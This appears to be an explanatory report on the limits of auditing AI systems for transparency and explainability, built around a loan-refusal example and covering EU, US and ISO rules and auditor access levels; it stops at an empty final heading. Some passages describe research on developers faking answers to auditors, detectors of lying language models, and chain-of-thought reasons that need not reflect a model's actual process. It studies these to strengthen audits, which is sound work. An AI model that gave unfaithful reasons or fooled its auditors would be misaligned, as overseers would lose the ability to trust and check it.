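# The limits of auditing AI systems for transparency and explainability

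## What an audit of transparency and explainability has to establish

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system against stated criteria, after which the auditor reports a conclusion. For transparency, the auditor checks whether the organisation behind the system has disclosed the right information to the people who need it. For explainability, the auditor checks whether people can get reasons for the system's outputs, and whether those reasons are true and useful. Laws, technical standards and commercial customers increasingly call for both.

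### Audits and auditors

The word "audit" came to AI from two sources, one of which is accounting and management. ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far the criteria are met. A criterion can come from a law, a contract or a company's own policy. Evidence is any verifiable record or statement of fact that is relevant to a criterion. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria, records a finding for each criterion, and draws a conclusion from all the findings.

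The idea of an audit also comes from social science. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) recounts that government economists developed the original audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Many researchers still use "algorithm audit" in that sense, to mean a targeted test of one behaviour, such as bias, often run by people with no tie to the company.

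Using the word "audit" loosely can mislead readers, who expect more from an audit than from a test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says an effective external audit must reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, because otherwise nobody can act on it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of whole AI systems and found that most had no external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied significantly. It concluded that they were closer to evaluations than to formal audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim about it is true. An audit can involve either or both.

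Audits differ in how independent the auditor is from the organisation being audited. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff do the work. In a contracted audit, the organisation hires a firm. In an independent audit, the auditor has no contract with the organisation and may be a regulator, a university group or a newspaper. Hartmann and colleagues call these first-, second- and third-party audits, but ISO uses the same labels differently. In ISO's usage, the second party is typically a customer checking a supplier, and third parties include certification bodies. A certification firm hired by the lender is therefore a third party under ISO's definition but a second party under Hartmann and colleagues' definition. The terms "internal", "contracted" and "independent" avoid this confusion.

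### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Transparency means disclosing relevant information about a system to those who need it, such as the fact that a model is involved in a decision or where its training data came from. Explainability means that a system's outputs can be accounted for by reasons a person can understand. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the model itself works, rather than someone's account of how it works.

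A system can be transparent, interpretable or explainable without being the other two. Suppose a bank publishes the data sources, the code and every parameter of a large neural network that scores loan applications. The bank is very transparent, but a refused applicant still has no idea why it refused her. Chen (2024) makes the same point in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report of a discussion among regulators, companies and academics in Singapore, noting that sending people all the model parameters does not help them understand an outcome. A second bank keeps its network secret but sends each refused applicant an accurate, readable reason. Its decisions are explainable, although the bank is not transparent and its network is not interpretable. A third bank uses a single rule, "refuse anyone in segment 41", where the segment is a code bought from a data vendor. The model is interpretable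 because anyone can follow the rule, but the reason it gives means nothing to an applicant until the vendor reveals what segment 41 is.

Definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats them as distinct characteristics in its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). There, transparency concerns what happened, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why, in the sense of what the output means to its user. This definition of interpretability differs from the one given above. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, counts interpretability as part of transparency. An auditor who meets the word "transparent" in a contract therefore has to find out what the parties meant by it before testing anything.

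Auditability is a separate property. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity of a system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. A lender that keeps complete logs and gives auditors access to them could be highly auditable while telling its applicants nothing. None of these properties makes a system good. NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. For example, a lender could truthfully disclose, in plain language, an illegal reason for its decision.

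### A refused loan and four claims

For example, a lender might use a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The model uses about thirty inputs, including income, existing debts, missed payments and length of credit history. The lender refuses applicants whose estimate is above a cutoff. It may have built the model itself or bought it from another firm. The firm that builds or supplies a system is its provider, and the firm that uses it on people is its deployer. The lender refuses one applicant and writes to her giving one reason, "high debt".

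Chen tells a simpler version of this story, in which an applicant called Alice is refused without being given a reason. She cannot improve her chances next time, and if a bias in the training data caused the refusal, it may go on affecting other people. In the United States, a creditor who refuses credit must state the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

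Someone who asks an auditor to confirm that this lender is "transparent and explainable" could be asking for any of four things:

1. The lender has disclosed the information it had to disclose.
2. The information it disclosed is true.
3. The reason it gave matches the way the model behaved.
4. The applicant can understand the reason and do something with it.

Some of these can easily hold while others fail. The lender may have sent the letter on time, with a reason in it, while its public documentation lists credit-bureau records as the only data source even though the model also uses the applicant's postcode. The disclosure then looks complete but is false. Or the documentation may be accurate and the letter misleading. The letter may cite the applicant's high debt, which she does have, but if the model would have given nearly the same estimate with her debts at zero, debt was not why the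 lender refused. The letter's explanation then lacks faithfulness, the technical term for how accurately an explanation represents the way the model behaves.

A reason can be faithful to the lender's decision and still be useless to the applicant. "High debt" doesn't tell her which debt the lender meant or how much lower it would need to be, and she may not notice that the figure on file is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues trace the American rule to two purposes. Legislators wanted to discourage discrimination by forcing creditors to account for their decisions, which requires faithful reasons. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and correct errors, so the reasons must be usable too.

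### Kinds of explanation

The reason "high debt" could have come from several different procedures, and the auditor has to test different things depending on which one was used. Most are post-hoc, which means a separate method produces the reason after the model has produced its output. Most are also local, meaning they explain one decision, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all applicants.

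Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs each through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In its simplest form, it starts from a reference profile, such as an approved applicant, and switches the entries one by one to the refused applicant's values, recording how much the score changes each time. Because the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders, and the shares add up to the difference between the two scores. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure of this type that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal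 letters. It groups related entries into factors, computes each factor's share against an approved profile, and reports the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal.

Rule-like explanations state a condition under which the output stays the same. The Anchors method searches for a short rule, such as "if debt exceeds 45% of income and credit history is under three years, the model's output is a refusal", and accepts it only if it holds for a high proportion, such as 95%, of altered records that satisfy the condition. A rule that meets this threshold may still cover very few applicants.

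A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed $6,000 less. Applicants find such explanations easy to act on if they can make the change. Usually many different changes would have reversed a refusal, and whoever writes the refusal letter chooses which to mention.

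A selected rationale marks some inputs as the ones that mattered, without scoring them. In a text system, these may be a few words of a document. People also make rationales from attributions by keeping the top few features and discarding their values. The lender's letter names a single factor, so it has this form whatever method produced it.

Large language models can produce another kind of explanation, one that requires no separate method. If a lender uses such a model to assess a loan application, the model can write out reasons for its recommendation, either beforehand, in reasoning text known as a chain of thought, or afterwards, in reply to a question. In both cases the model generates the reasons as it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe what produced the recommendation.

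### Why there is no answer key

Accuracy is comparatively easy to audit. NIST adopts a standard definition of accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", and the lender has such values for the applicants it accepted. After two years, its records show which of them repaid, and an auditor can compare the model's estimates with those outcomes. The auditor cannot make this comparison for applicants the lender refused, because they have no repayment records.

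An auditor usually has no record of the true reason for a refusal. The model combined thirty entries into one number, and no step in that calculation identifies debt, for example, as the reason. But an old-fashioned scorecard adds up points for each entry, so an auditor can see how each one affected the applicant's score. Researchers can also build artificial models with a known reason planted in them. Even with a scorecard, the main reasons for a refusal can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The official interpretation of the American rule gives two acceptable methods, one using the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score and the other using the average among all applicants. The two methods can produce different principal reasons for the same person.

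The problem is worse with more complex models, and Shanklin and colleagues give an example that fits the lender well. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past missed payments add 3 by themselves, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. Whichever of the two interacting factors switches first leaves the score unchanged, and the second changes it by 4, so the Shapley average gives each of them 2. A letter with room for two reasons will therefore name the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure was a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

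High debt was a principal reason for this refusal if the term means a factor whose correction would have helped most, but not if it means a factor with one of the largest shares of the total. Ranking factors by what each would change alone does not settle the question either. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one does not remove the penalty, so the penalty is not counted toward either factor in the ranking.

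Shanklin and colleagues argue that this comes mostly from ambiguity in the explanations, which better instruments will not reduce, rather than from ordinary measurement error. A bare reason such as "high debt" can mean that the output depended on debt, or that debt was enough by itself to produce it. Existing tests of faithfulness are based on different readings and can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. If this account is right, as it seems to be at least for attributions and rationales, the auditor has to decide what the reason means, and justify that choice by the purpose of the letter, before any test can give a meaningful result.

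The auditor has more to check the other claims against, though none is trivial to verify. The auditor can check completeness against a list of required items, and truth against the lender's records, if the lender opens them. Usability also has no reference answer, but the auditor can at least give people the letter and watch what they do with it. In *Measure*, part of its guidance on managing AI risk, NIST asks organisations to properly document the characteristics they will not or cannot measure.

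### The order of the work

Under ISO's guidelines, an auditor sets the scope and criteria, checks that the audit is feasible, reviews documents, collects and verifies evidence, and reports a conclusion. An audit of the lender can follow the same steps. The auditor first turns the relevant laws and standards into testable criteria, then negotiates access to the system and its records, since access limits every later check. Next, the auditor compares the lender's published information with what it was required to disclose and with the facts. The auditor then tests the stated reasons against the model's behaviour, allowing for the possibility that the provider has arranged for them to look good. If a language model wrote the reasons, testing them requires separate methods, and with deep enough access the auditor can also examine the model's internals. After that, the auditor tests the explanations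 with the people who have to use them. Finally, the auditor signs an opinion, whose weight depends on who the auditor is and how precisely the wording matches the evidence.

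## Choosing the criteria: what laws and standards require

Before testing the lender's letter, the auditor has to state what would count as a failure. The relevant laws rarely define this. They require a system to be "sufficiently transparent" or an explanation to be "meaningful", so two careful people can disagree about whether the same letter qualifies.

### From a duty to a criterion

An auditor turns a duty into a criterion by restating it as a claim that obtainable evidence could prove false. The auditor first works out who owes the duty, to whom, and from what date. Then, for each term that is open to interpretation, the auditor decides what evidence is relevant and how much is enough, and records why.

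Some legal duties are easy to turn into audit criteria. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. If the lender takes applications through a chatbot, the auditor could write a criterion that anyone can check by opening it: "Before the applicant can send a first message, the chat window displays a statement that she is talking to an AI system."

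Even this sentence reflects the auditor's choices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compilation by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording, under which people must get the notice in a "clear and distinguishable manner" no later than the first interaction. The auditor has decided that a line in the chat window is enough. The Act also exempts the provider if the fact would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", but the criterion leaves out this exception. A chatbot that is obviously a machine could therefore fail the audit even though its provider has not broken the law. That is acceptable if the report states that the criterion is stricter than the legal duty, but otherwise readers will mistake a failed criterion for a breach.

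### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the lender's model is in this class. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

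The omnibus also clarified an exemption for existing systems. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk duties apply to that type only after a significant change to its design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A lender that starts using its model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside these duties indefinitely. Before assessing transparency, the auditor may have to decide whether retraining the model each year on new repayment data counts as a significant change.

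The delay did not affect Article 50. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk, as the law firm Goodwin's guide *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses. Providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output. But Article 50 does very little for the refused applicant, because it covers chatbots, synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and a model that scores a completed form in the background falls into none of these categories. The European Commission published guidelines on the article in July 2026, and there is a code of practice on AI-generated content, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But an auditor can't treat following the code as proof of compliance, because under the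 omnibus, codes of this kind create no presumption of conformity.

Article 13 sets out the Act's main transparency duty for high-risk systems, which providers owe to deployers. The provider must make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The article lists what the instructions must contain, including the provider's contact details, the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and circumstances that could affect that accuracy. An auditor can quickly turn most of this list into yes-or-no checks.

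The list is much weaker on explanation. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A provider whose model has no such ability could argue that the item doesn't apply. The auditor then has to rely on the general clause, where "interpret" has at least two plausible meanings. To interpret an estimate of 14%, a loan officer might only need to know that about 14 in 100 similar applicants fail to repay, or she might need to know why this applicant got 14%. The provider can satisfy the first reading with one sentence in the manual, while the second may require a different model. Article 13 also sets no threshold for "sufficiently", so the auditor can't tell from it whether a system passes if eight loan officers in ten read the estimate correctly.

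It is also hard for the instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", since a full account of a thirty-input model could easily run to eighty pages. If the lender built its own model, it is both provider and deployer, so it is also the reader of its own instructions.

Only Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers the applicant's situation. A person can demand an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects her, and she considers the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender could read "main elements" as the factors that raised the applicant's estimated risk, or as the steps of the decision. Under the second reading, it could answer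 that a model estimated her risk, the estimate was above the cutoff, and an employee confirmed the refusal. That answer would be clear and true, but she would not learn from it whether her debts had raised the estimate.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the omnibus did not change that date. But the right covers only decisions that use a high-risk system, and the omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. One could argue equally well that the right has applied since August, because the Act already lists the high-risk uses, or that it cannot apply until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then. An auditor working in late 2026 can reasonably test the lender against Article 86 as preparation for a coming duty, but should not report a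 shortfall as a breach.

### The missing standards

European product law usually handles vague duties by having legislators state the goal and standards bodies write the technical detail. Once a reference to such a "harmonised" standard is published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to have met the duties it covers. For Article 13, a harmonised standard could define "sufficiently" in measurable terms.

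The standards are late, and the standards committee had still not published them in July 2026. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explained the postponement partly as a way to give the committee time. The recitals to the European Union's omnibus cite the delay as a reason for the new dates, and warn of "divergent interpretation" across member states if supporting material does not arrive in time.

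The lack of standards matters more for credit scoring because providers assess their own systems. If the provider of a biometric system has no harmonised standard or official specification to follow, it must bring in a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess conformity. A credit-scoring provider uses the Act's internal-control procedure to assess itself whether or not standards exist, then signs a declaration that its system meets the requirements. So if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the provider of a lender's system will decide both what "sufficiently transparent" means and whether the system meets that definition.

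### Meaningful information: the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Even without the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. One of its recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a loan officer really does reconsider each case, the lender may fall outside this right, but Article 86 of the AI Act would still cover it.

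The most useful guide to the phrase is the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had reached the score. CK then asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The agency had disclosed nothing further, but the council refused, finding that the agency had met its duty under the same legal phrase.

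The information CK received also appeared to be false. It showed that CK's credit standing was very good, while the profiling behind the refusal had produced the opposite result.

A second Austrian court, now responsible for enforcement, took roughly the approach an auditor would and appointed an expert to specify what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list contained the data about CK that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also included a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The list is a good criterion because an auditor can check whether each item is in the file.

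The Court of Justice took a different approach and held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The explanation has to let her understand which of her data the agency used, and the complexity of the system is no excuse for failing to give one. In a case like hers, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation is the most concrete form the judgment offers. A lender that adopts it has good support in the judgment, but a national court could still find it insufficient.

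The judges also read the word "meaningful" broadly. They compared the language versions of the GDPR and found that some stress usefulness and others relevance or importance, while the English and German words can mean intelligible as well as valuable. They treated all these senses as complementary, so an auditor can't test only the easiest one.

Companies often answer such requests by invoking trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet did. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The ruling gives private auditors no right to see the material,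 because they are neither authorities nor courts.

An auditor could turn the judgment into criteria for the lender along these lines:

| What the ruling requires | A possible criterion | What the auditor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The person can understand which of her data the company used | The reply identifies every input about her that the model received | Whether thirty inputs may be grouped under a few headings |
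| The explanation covers what the company "actually applied" | The reply describes the model version that, according to the logs, produced her estimate | How closely a short description must match the model |
| The explanation is concise and intelligible | The reply fits on one page and avoids technical terms | Both limits, since the ruling sets neither |
| Disputed secrets go to an authority or court | Whenever the lender withheld something as secret, its records show that it submitted the material | Very little |

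The Austrian court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can verify it, since a company could otherwise send false information undetected. The Court did not include this condition in its answer. CK has a right to a true explanation of the logic, but she is not guaranteed the means to verify it. In practice, verification is left to authorities, courts and auditors.

### Principal reasons in the United States

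The American duty is older and, on its face, more precise. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a creditor that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons. Both "specific" and "principal" are open to interpretation. "High debt" may be specific enough for a scorecard with a single debt entry, but if the model has separate inputs for card balances, car loans and student loans, an auditor could fairly require the creditor to say which one mattered. "Principal" implies a ranking, which can change with the group the creditor compares the applicant to, as the comparison methods in the official interpretation show.

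For a few years, auditors had federal guidance on complex models. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued a circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, creditors that use AI or machine learning must still disclose the specific principal reasons for a decision. In a further circular, the CFPB (2023) took the position that a lender may not tick a reason on the checklist in the regulator's sample forms if that reason does not accurately describe the decision.

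The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The page does not list the official interpretation of Regulation B.

The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for consumers, argues that the withdrawal changes little, because guidance never had the force of law, the bureau identified no error in any particular document, and courts can still find the reasoning persuasive (NCLC, 2025). This seems right about the duty itself, which comes from the statute and the regulation, but the withdrawal makes an auditor's work harder. In 2024 she could cite the regulator when she failed a lender for ticking a reason that didn't fit. Now she has to derive the same criterion from Regulation B and defend the inference herself to a client whose lawyers will mention the withdrawal.

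### What the ISO/IEC documents supply

Judging by their titles, two international documents from 2025 might fill these gaps. ISO publishes both jointly with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, is a transparency taxonomy. It specifies a set of "information elements", explains what each one means, and relates it to the objectives of different stakeholders (ISO, 2025). An auditor can use such a taxonomy to make sure that "the lender has disclosed its data sources" means the same thing to the lender, the provider and the report's readers. The auditor can also check the lender's documentation against the full list, which makes missing elements easier to notice. But a taxonomy only names and sorts kinds of information. ISO's abstract mentions no minimum set that every organisation must disclose, and no level of detail that counts as enough.

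ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published two months earlier, covers explainability. According to the abstract in Danish Standards' *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), it describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of stakeholders, including academia, industry, policy makers and end users, and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives. This should help an auditor judge a SHAP chart that the lender sends to applicants, since the obvious objection is that the chart suits a developer's objective better than an applicant's. The abstract again mentions no threshold, such as how accurate an explanation must be or how many readers must understand it.

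A statement that the lender "follows" either document is therefore little evidence of whether its refusal letters are any good. European standards bodies have adopted the taxonomy as EN ISO/IEC 12792, but this does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act, which would require the Official Journal to publish a reference to it.

### One letter, two criteria

Since neither the laws nor these documents supply a threshold, the auditor has to set one, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 10%. The applicant's estimate is 14%, and her letter gives one reason, "high debt". The auditor replaces some of her inputs with the average values of applicants who only just passed, runs the model again, and gets these results:

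| Inputs replaced | Estimated probability of default |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Debts | 11% |
| Missed payments | 12% |
| Length of credit history | 13% |
| Debts and missed payments | 9% |

One auditor takes "principal reason" to mean the factor that mattered most, so the auditor's criterion is that the letter must name the input whose replacement lowers the estimate most. Replacing the debts lowers it by three points, more than replacing any other single input, so the letter passes.

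Another auditor takes it to mean a reason that accounts for the refusal, and writes this test: "Replacing the inputs named in the letter brings the estimate down to the cutoff or below." With typical debts, the applicant's estimate would still be 11% and the lender would still refuse her, so the letter fails. It would have passed both tests if it had also named the missed payments.

Neither auditor has made a mistake. Naming the largest factor serves the first purpose of the American rule, accountability, well enough, but it does little for the second, helping applicants. This applicant could spend two years paying down her debts, apply again, and be turned away a second time. That is a strong argument for the stricter test, and it is even stronger in Europe, because the Court of Justice specifically mentioned telling people what would have led to a different result.

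An auditor who runs the model before choosing a criterion can use the table to give the lender whichever answer it prefers, and defend that answer honestly. As a simple safeguard, the auditor writes down the criterion and the reason for it before seeing any results, and the report states the criterion next to the finding.

### Should the terms stay open?

There is a good case for leaving the law vague. Article 13 covers systems used in hiring, education, border control and lending, and their deployers range from banks with departments for checking models to employers with no technical staff. Any fixed list of required information would give some deployers too much and others too little. Precise rules can also require the wrong thing. The Austrian expert's list was the most checkable standard proposed in CK's case, but the Court of Justice held that its central item, the formula, could not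 satisfy the duty by itself. The American regulator's sample forms were also specific, but their checklist tempted lenders to tick the nearest item whether or not it was true.

The argument against leaving the terms open is that they cause problems until their meaning is settled. CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for an authoritative reading of one phrase, in a dispute about €10 a month, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few refused applicants would persist that long. Meanwhile, a provider that assesses itself has an incentive to read the terms leniently, and a lender can choose an auditor who does the same. Results also stop being comparable, because two systems said to meet Article 13 may have met quite different requirements. Auditors of online platforms have already had the same trouble with undefined terms in the Digital Services Act.

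On balance, the argument for flexibility is convincing for statutes but much less so for criteria. A legislature can't sensibly decide how many loan officers must read a risk estimate correctly. People who know lending can, though the company under audit shouldn't be the one to decide. The AI Act allows for this. If the standards bodies don't deliver the standards requested of them, the Commission may adopt "common specifications", and a provider that departs from these has to show that its alternative is at least equivalent. A contract can also set criteria, on a smaller scale. A bank buying a scoring model could require, for instance, that every stated reason pass the stricter of the two tests above. Its auditor would then have a threshold that neither she nor the provider had picked after the fact.

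## Getting access to the system and its records

Once the criteria are written down, the auditor asks the lender for what she needs to test them. The lender might give her a login to its online application form, or it might give her the model file, the source code and three years of records.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five levels:

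- **Black-box access:** the auditor chooses inputs, sends them to the system and sees the outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** she also gets limited information about the inner workings, such as the probability behind a yes-or-no answer, or some of the activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output).
- **White-box access:** she can inspect the weights (the parameters set in training), compute gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes), and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples she picks.
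- **De facto white-box access:** she can run the same computations through an interface on the company's servers, but can't copy the weights.
- **Outside-the-box access:** she gets material from around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues include logs here.

Outside-the-box access is independent of other kinds of access. For example, an auditor can have all the training data without being able to query the model.

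| Access | What the auditor can find out about the loan model | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether lower debts would turn the refusal into an approval | Which part of the system refused |
| Grey-box | How far each input moves the estimated risk, even if the refusal stands | How the network combines the inputs |
| De facto white-box | Whether the network infers something the lender never gave it, such as ethnicity | Whether the lender uses this same model on real applicants |
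| White-box | The same, with a copy she can keep and rerun | Where the training data came from |
| Outside-the-box | Whether the published data sources are true, and which version refused the applicant | How the model treats cases that the records don't cover |

The criteria an auditor can test also depend on her access. Replacing the refused applicant's inputs one at a time never brought the applicant's estimate down to the lender's cutoff. If the interface returns only "approved" or "refused", each of those tests returns "refused", and the auditor can't directly tell which input mattered most. She can still test whether debt alone accounts for the refusal, because that depends only on whether the application would pass. If each query also returned the estimate, she could test both criteria.

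The labels for levels of access are not standard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning in the white-box levels. An access agreement should therefore list the operations the auditor may perform.

### What queries alone can miss

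Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is a poor basis for judging explanations, partly because there are too many possible inputs to test. Even if each of the lender's thirty inputs could take only two values, there would be about a billion different applications. The auditor therefore tests a sample, which can easily miss rare behaviour. If a hidden penalty affects one applicant in 50,000, there is an 82% chance that 10,000 randomly chosen applications won't include a single case. She can choose her queries more cleverly, but only if she has some idea of what to look for.

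Deployed systems also have parts that an outsider can't test separately. The lender may run a fraud filter before the model, and a refusal from either looks the same. Suppose the filter refused the applicant because her address didn't match her bank records, but the software that writes the letters used only the model's calculation and gave "high debt" as the reason. The auditor can learn from queries that lower debts would not have helped, but not that the filter was responsible. If the lender let the auditor switch the filter off, one more query would show whether it caused the refusal.

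Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box explanation methods, which rely on altered inputs, often fail to identify causes. An auditor might set the applicant's debts to zero but leave her monthly repayments at $900. The training data contained no such person, so the model's output may reveal little about real applicants with low debts. For a model as small as the lender's, though, this objection seems weaker than the paper suggests. An auditor who knows how the inputs depend on each other can change them together and directly observe how the model handles a different, realistic application. The problem is harder with language models, whose input is free text rather than a list of fields.

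An auditor with only black-box access also has trouble knowing whether a model's answers are genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers to serve as the audited models, then trained detectors to spot the false answers, varying the detectors' access, data and size. Detectors given only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, regardless of their size or how much data they had.

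Detectors did better with deeper access to the system. The researchers scored them by how reliably they ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when detectors saw the raw number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the network's last hidden layer, and by a further 0.05 with its first. These were toy models with five inputs and one style of cheating, so the exact gains won't carry over to a lender. The chance-level result probably will, because nobody can tell from a bare "refused" which application produced it.

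### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the least an auditor needs for a meaningful audit. A company might instead offer its training data, a description of its training procedure, or the model's architecture without the weights, but the same data or architecture can produce many different models. An auditor can't learn from a lender's training data alone how its model treats a particular applicant, but can find out by submitting her application to the model. These other kinds of access can still be useful. Around 2017, for instance, one objective in Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. An early audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify that choice.

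Black-box access also exposes little of the company's technology and lets the auditor test situations that have not come up yet, such as applications from a city the lender plans to enter. The same test works after the lender replaces its model with a completely different one, provided the inputs and outputs keep their format, so auditors could standardise it and repeat it cheaply. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

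Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always enough, and cite Casper and colleagues on how deeper access can help to correct a fault. They also accept that black-box tests can't establish what a developer intended, and may not reveal whether the model behaved unreasonably in a specific case. Both groups want auditors to have some information about how the company built the system, but they disagree about how much access auditors should get by default. Casper and colleagues consider white-box and thorough outside-the-box access necessary for rigour, while Cen and Alur think that full access to the development process is often unnecessary, and that auditing at scale requires procedures that do not depend on each system's design.

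The better default depends on the question. Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's hiring law, which requires bias audits that compare selection rates across groups. Those rates are averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate them from outputs. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support this. When they estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the estimating model was large enough. A refusal letter, however, concerns an individual case, and Cen and Alur concede that their method is weak for such cases.

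Deeper access also has diminishing returns. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer raised the detectors' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. On kinds of lies absent from their training data, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An auditor in a hard negotiation could reasonably settle for access to part of the internals, but even full access may not reveal problems of a new kind.

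Cen and Alur also write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the auditor is querying the system that real applicants face. Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, found that outputs alone can do little to confirm that the two systems are the same.

### Reasons for refusing access, and remedies

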